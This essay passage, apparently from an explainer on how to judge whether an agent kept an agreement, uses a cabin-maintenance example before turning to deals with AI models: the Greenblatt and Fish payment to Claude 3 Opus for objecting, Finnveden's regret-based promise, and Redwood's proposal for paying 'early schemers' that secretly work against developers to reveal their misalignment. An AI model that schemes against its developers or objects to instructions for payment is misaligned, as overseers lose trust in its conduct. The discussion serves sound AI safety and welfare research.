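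At the end, Mara should give separate answers about whether Tom did what he agreed to do and how satisfied she is. This helps only if she can keep the two judgments apart, and the students Baron and Hershey tested had trouble judging decisions separately from their outcomes. Disappointment is less likely to affect her answers if the questions are specific. If Mara hates her oil lamps, she may hesitate over "Did Tom keep his word?", but she can easily answer "Did you find any wiring?"

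An independent adjudicator doesn't have to live with the lamps and has no money at stake, but she may still hold bad luck against Tom, as the third parties in Brownback and Kuhn's study did with the agents they judged. She should therefore read and judge his reasons for choosing cedar shingles before she hears about the frost. She also depends on the records, so if nobody photographed the gutters, she will have to guess whether Tom cleared them.

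### Mara's agreement, rewritten

With these devices, Mara's agreement might read as follows.

| Device | What Mara and Tom write |
|---|---|
| Criteria | No wiring, generator or solar panels. Battery-powered alarms and torches are fine. Tom clears the gutters every October, inspects the roof every spring and repairs any leak within a month of finding it. |
| Changes of mind | Mara can stop any job at once. Tom may install wiring only if she asks in writing, confirms it a month later and agrees a price. |
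| Log | Tom emails Mara his reasons and evidence on the day of any decision that costs more than $200. He photographs the gutters after clearing them. |
| Repeated ratings | Every August, Mara scores the cabin as it is and as she imagines it with electricity. If she scores the imagined one higher, Tom must ask her what she wants. |
| Separate questions | At the end, Mara says whether Tom carried out each duty. She then says how much she likes the cabin. |
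| Adjudicator | A surveyor whom they choose together settles disputes about Tom's work. She judges his decisions before learning how they turned out, and doesn't see Mara's satisfaction scores. |

Suppose that Tom keeps the cabin plain and Mara again gives it a 4. She says he neglected the place, so they call in the surveyor. The surveyor finds no wiring and sees from the log that Tom took good advice about the shingles. But she finds gutter photographs from only four of the five Octobers, and one wall has begun to rot below a blocked gutter. She might conclude that Tom kept the cabin unelectrified, chose the roof sensibly and probably neglected the gutters one autumn. These findings are much more informative than the 4, and they would be equally true if Mara loved the place and gave it a 9.

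The new agreement would also have changed what Tom had to do. Mara's tastes changed at the start of year four, so in August of that year she would have scored the plain cabin 4 and the imagined one 9. Under the old agreement, Tom would have been sensible to ask her about such a change if he had reason to suspect it, but under the new one he would have broken a promise by not asking, even though he had kept the cabin exactly as she ordered it.

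Suppose he does ask, and she requests wiring and confirms it a month later. If the electrician finishes by the start of year five, her scores for the five years add up to

8 + 8 + 8 + 4 + 9 = 37.

Leaving the cabin plain throughout gives 32, and wiring it as soon as her tastes changed would have given 42. By this measure, asking her every year recovers half of the difference. A rating in year five comes too late to recover any of it.

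All this would be excessive for many jobs. A surveyor's fee could use up much of Tom's $10,000, and he might spend more time answering emails than working on the gutters. For a small agreement, a clear instruction and a phone call every August would probably provide most of the benefit.

### When the beneficiary is an AI model

Tom knows whom to ask, because Mara is one person and he can ring her. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has described an agreement in which this was much less clear. He and Kyle Fish, the model welfare lead at Anthropic, published the results in 2025. In their experiment, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus received instructions that conflicted with its values, and it could object to them. Some versions of the prompt included a promise that if it objected, Fish would have at least $2,000 to spend on its interests.

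The same model can run many times in separate conversations, called instances, so the offer needed a limit. Each further instance that objected would add half as much as the one before:

$2,000 + $1,000 + $500 + … = $4,000.

Because so many instances objected, the researchers owed the full $4,000, and Fish had to work out how the model wanted to spend it. He read about ten transcripts from each main version of the experiment and continued seven of the conversations, mostly ones in which the model had addressed him or asked to follow up with him. Some of its requests related to the harm under discussion, such as financial scams against elderly people. Others were for work on making AI ethical and beneficial. When the model suggested something more complicated, such as organising a workshop, Fish pushed for uses that were easier to carry out.

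He gave $2,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, because most of the requests concerned good values in AI systems and the model had named that organisation. Another $1,500 went to a fund for recommended animal charities, which matched many requests from conversations about animal welfare. The last $500 went to a global development fund as a stand-in for various requests to help people, for example by spreading accurate information about vaccines.

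The researchers therefore paid what they had promised. Another of their statements was true but potentially misleading. The prompt said that objections would go to the welfare lead, and they did, but Fish had time to review only some of them. Greenblatt regrets that the wording might have suggested that all of them would be reviewed.

It is harder to say whether the donations served the model's interests, because its answers varied. In one conversation with Fish, it wrote that it had no interests or needs that required a budget. Its answers also depended on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. The experiment and the conversations behind the donations used a temperature of 1. When Fish tried 0, the model's answers were consistently sceptical about having a budget. They raised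 the concern that money would make its ethical objections seem transactional, though they usually still suggested ways to spend it.

Fish also held follow-up chats with another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, Sonnet replied that it had no concerns or values that carried over between conversations. A reader of Greenblatt's post took this to mean that Sonnet had continued a chat begun by Opus, and suggested that Sonnet could tell the earlier words weren't its own.

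Suppose someone now wanted the donations rated. The conversations in which the model objected are over. A new instance of Opus could read the transcripts, but its verdict might depend on the sampling temperature, and Sonnet might disclaim any interest. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, raises the same problem for deals with AI in general, since it is unclear whether a deal with one chat instance or persona binds any other.

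The best candidate is probably the model that received the offer, with the original conversation and settings restored, because the promise was addressed to it. An assessor could ask it many times to see how much its answers vary. Nobody can question Mara as she was when she signed the agreement, but a company that stores a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can run the same model again years later.

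Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, has suggested a more general promise to AIs. If an AI does something that it reasonably believes will help humans and harm its own interests, and the humans later find out, they would try to share enough of the benefit that the AI doesn't regret helping.

Finnveden doesn't want the payment to depend only on how things turn out, because some actions have a small chance of making an enormous difference. Suppose an AI reports a fault that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and the humans are willing to share a tenth of what the report saves them. If they pay by results, they owe $1 million in 1% of cases and nothing in the rest. If they pay by the savings expected at the time, they owe $10,000 in every case. The average cost is the same, but many small payments are probably easier to afford than a rare huge one. The AI may also prefer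 small payments if each extra dollar matters less to it than the last.

A promise about regret should also specify a date. Developers can retrain an AI, so they might be able to remove its regret without giving it anything. To prevent this, the promise could refer to the interests the AI had when it helped.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses who should hold the money and who should check the deal when one party is an AI that secretly works against its developers but is too weak to have much chance of taking control. If the AI helped, for example by revealing its own misalignment, a foundation would receive a donation earmarked for the AI's interests. Trustees would represent the AI and decide with it how to use the money, as long as the use was legal and didn't endanger humanity.

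Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until investigators could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. That might take years, because they would need better tools for understanding what the AI had been trying to do. The foundation would have to make sure that someone preserved the AI's weights, its important conversations and records of its actions.

The delay makes sense because the investigators would be checking conduct. A stored record of what an agent did stays the same, and later tools may make it easier to read. But Redwood Research acknowledges that the arrangement wouldn't suit an AI that strongly prefers using its resources now. An AI also can't rely on the courts to enforce a contract, because it isn't a legal person. The proposal therefore relies partly on finding trustees who care about representing the AI.

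Existing deals have been simpler. *Making deals with AIs* describes a contest in which models could report their own misalignment for a share of $100, which the organisers divided by how valuable they judged each report to be. Fish also worked for the company that made the model he was paying. This may not matter much when the sums are small, but with more at stake, an AI would have good reason to want someone other than the payer to decide whether it had earned the money.
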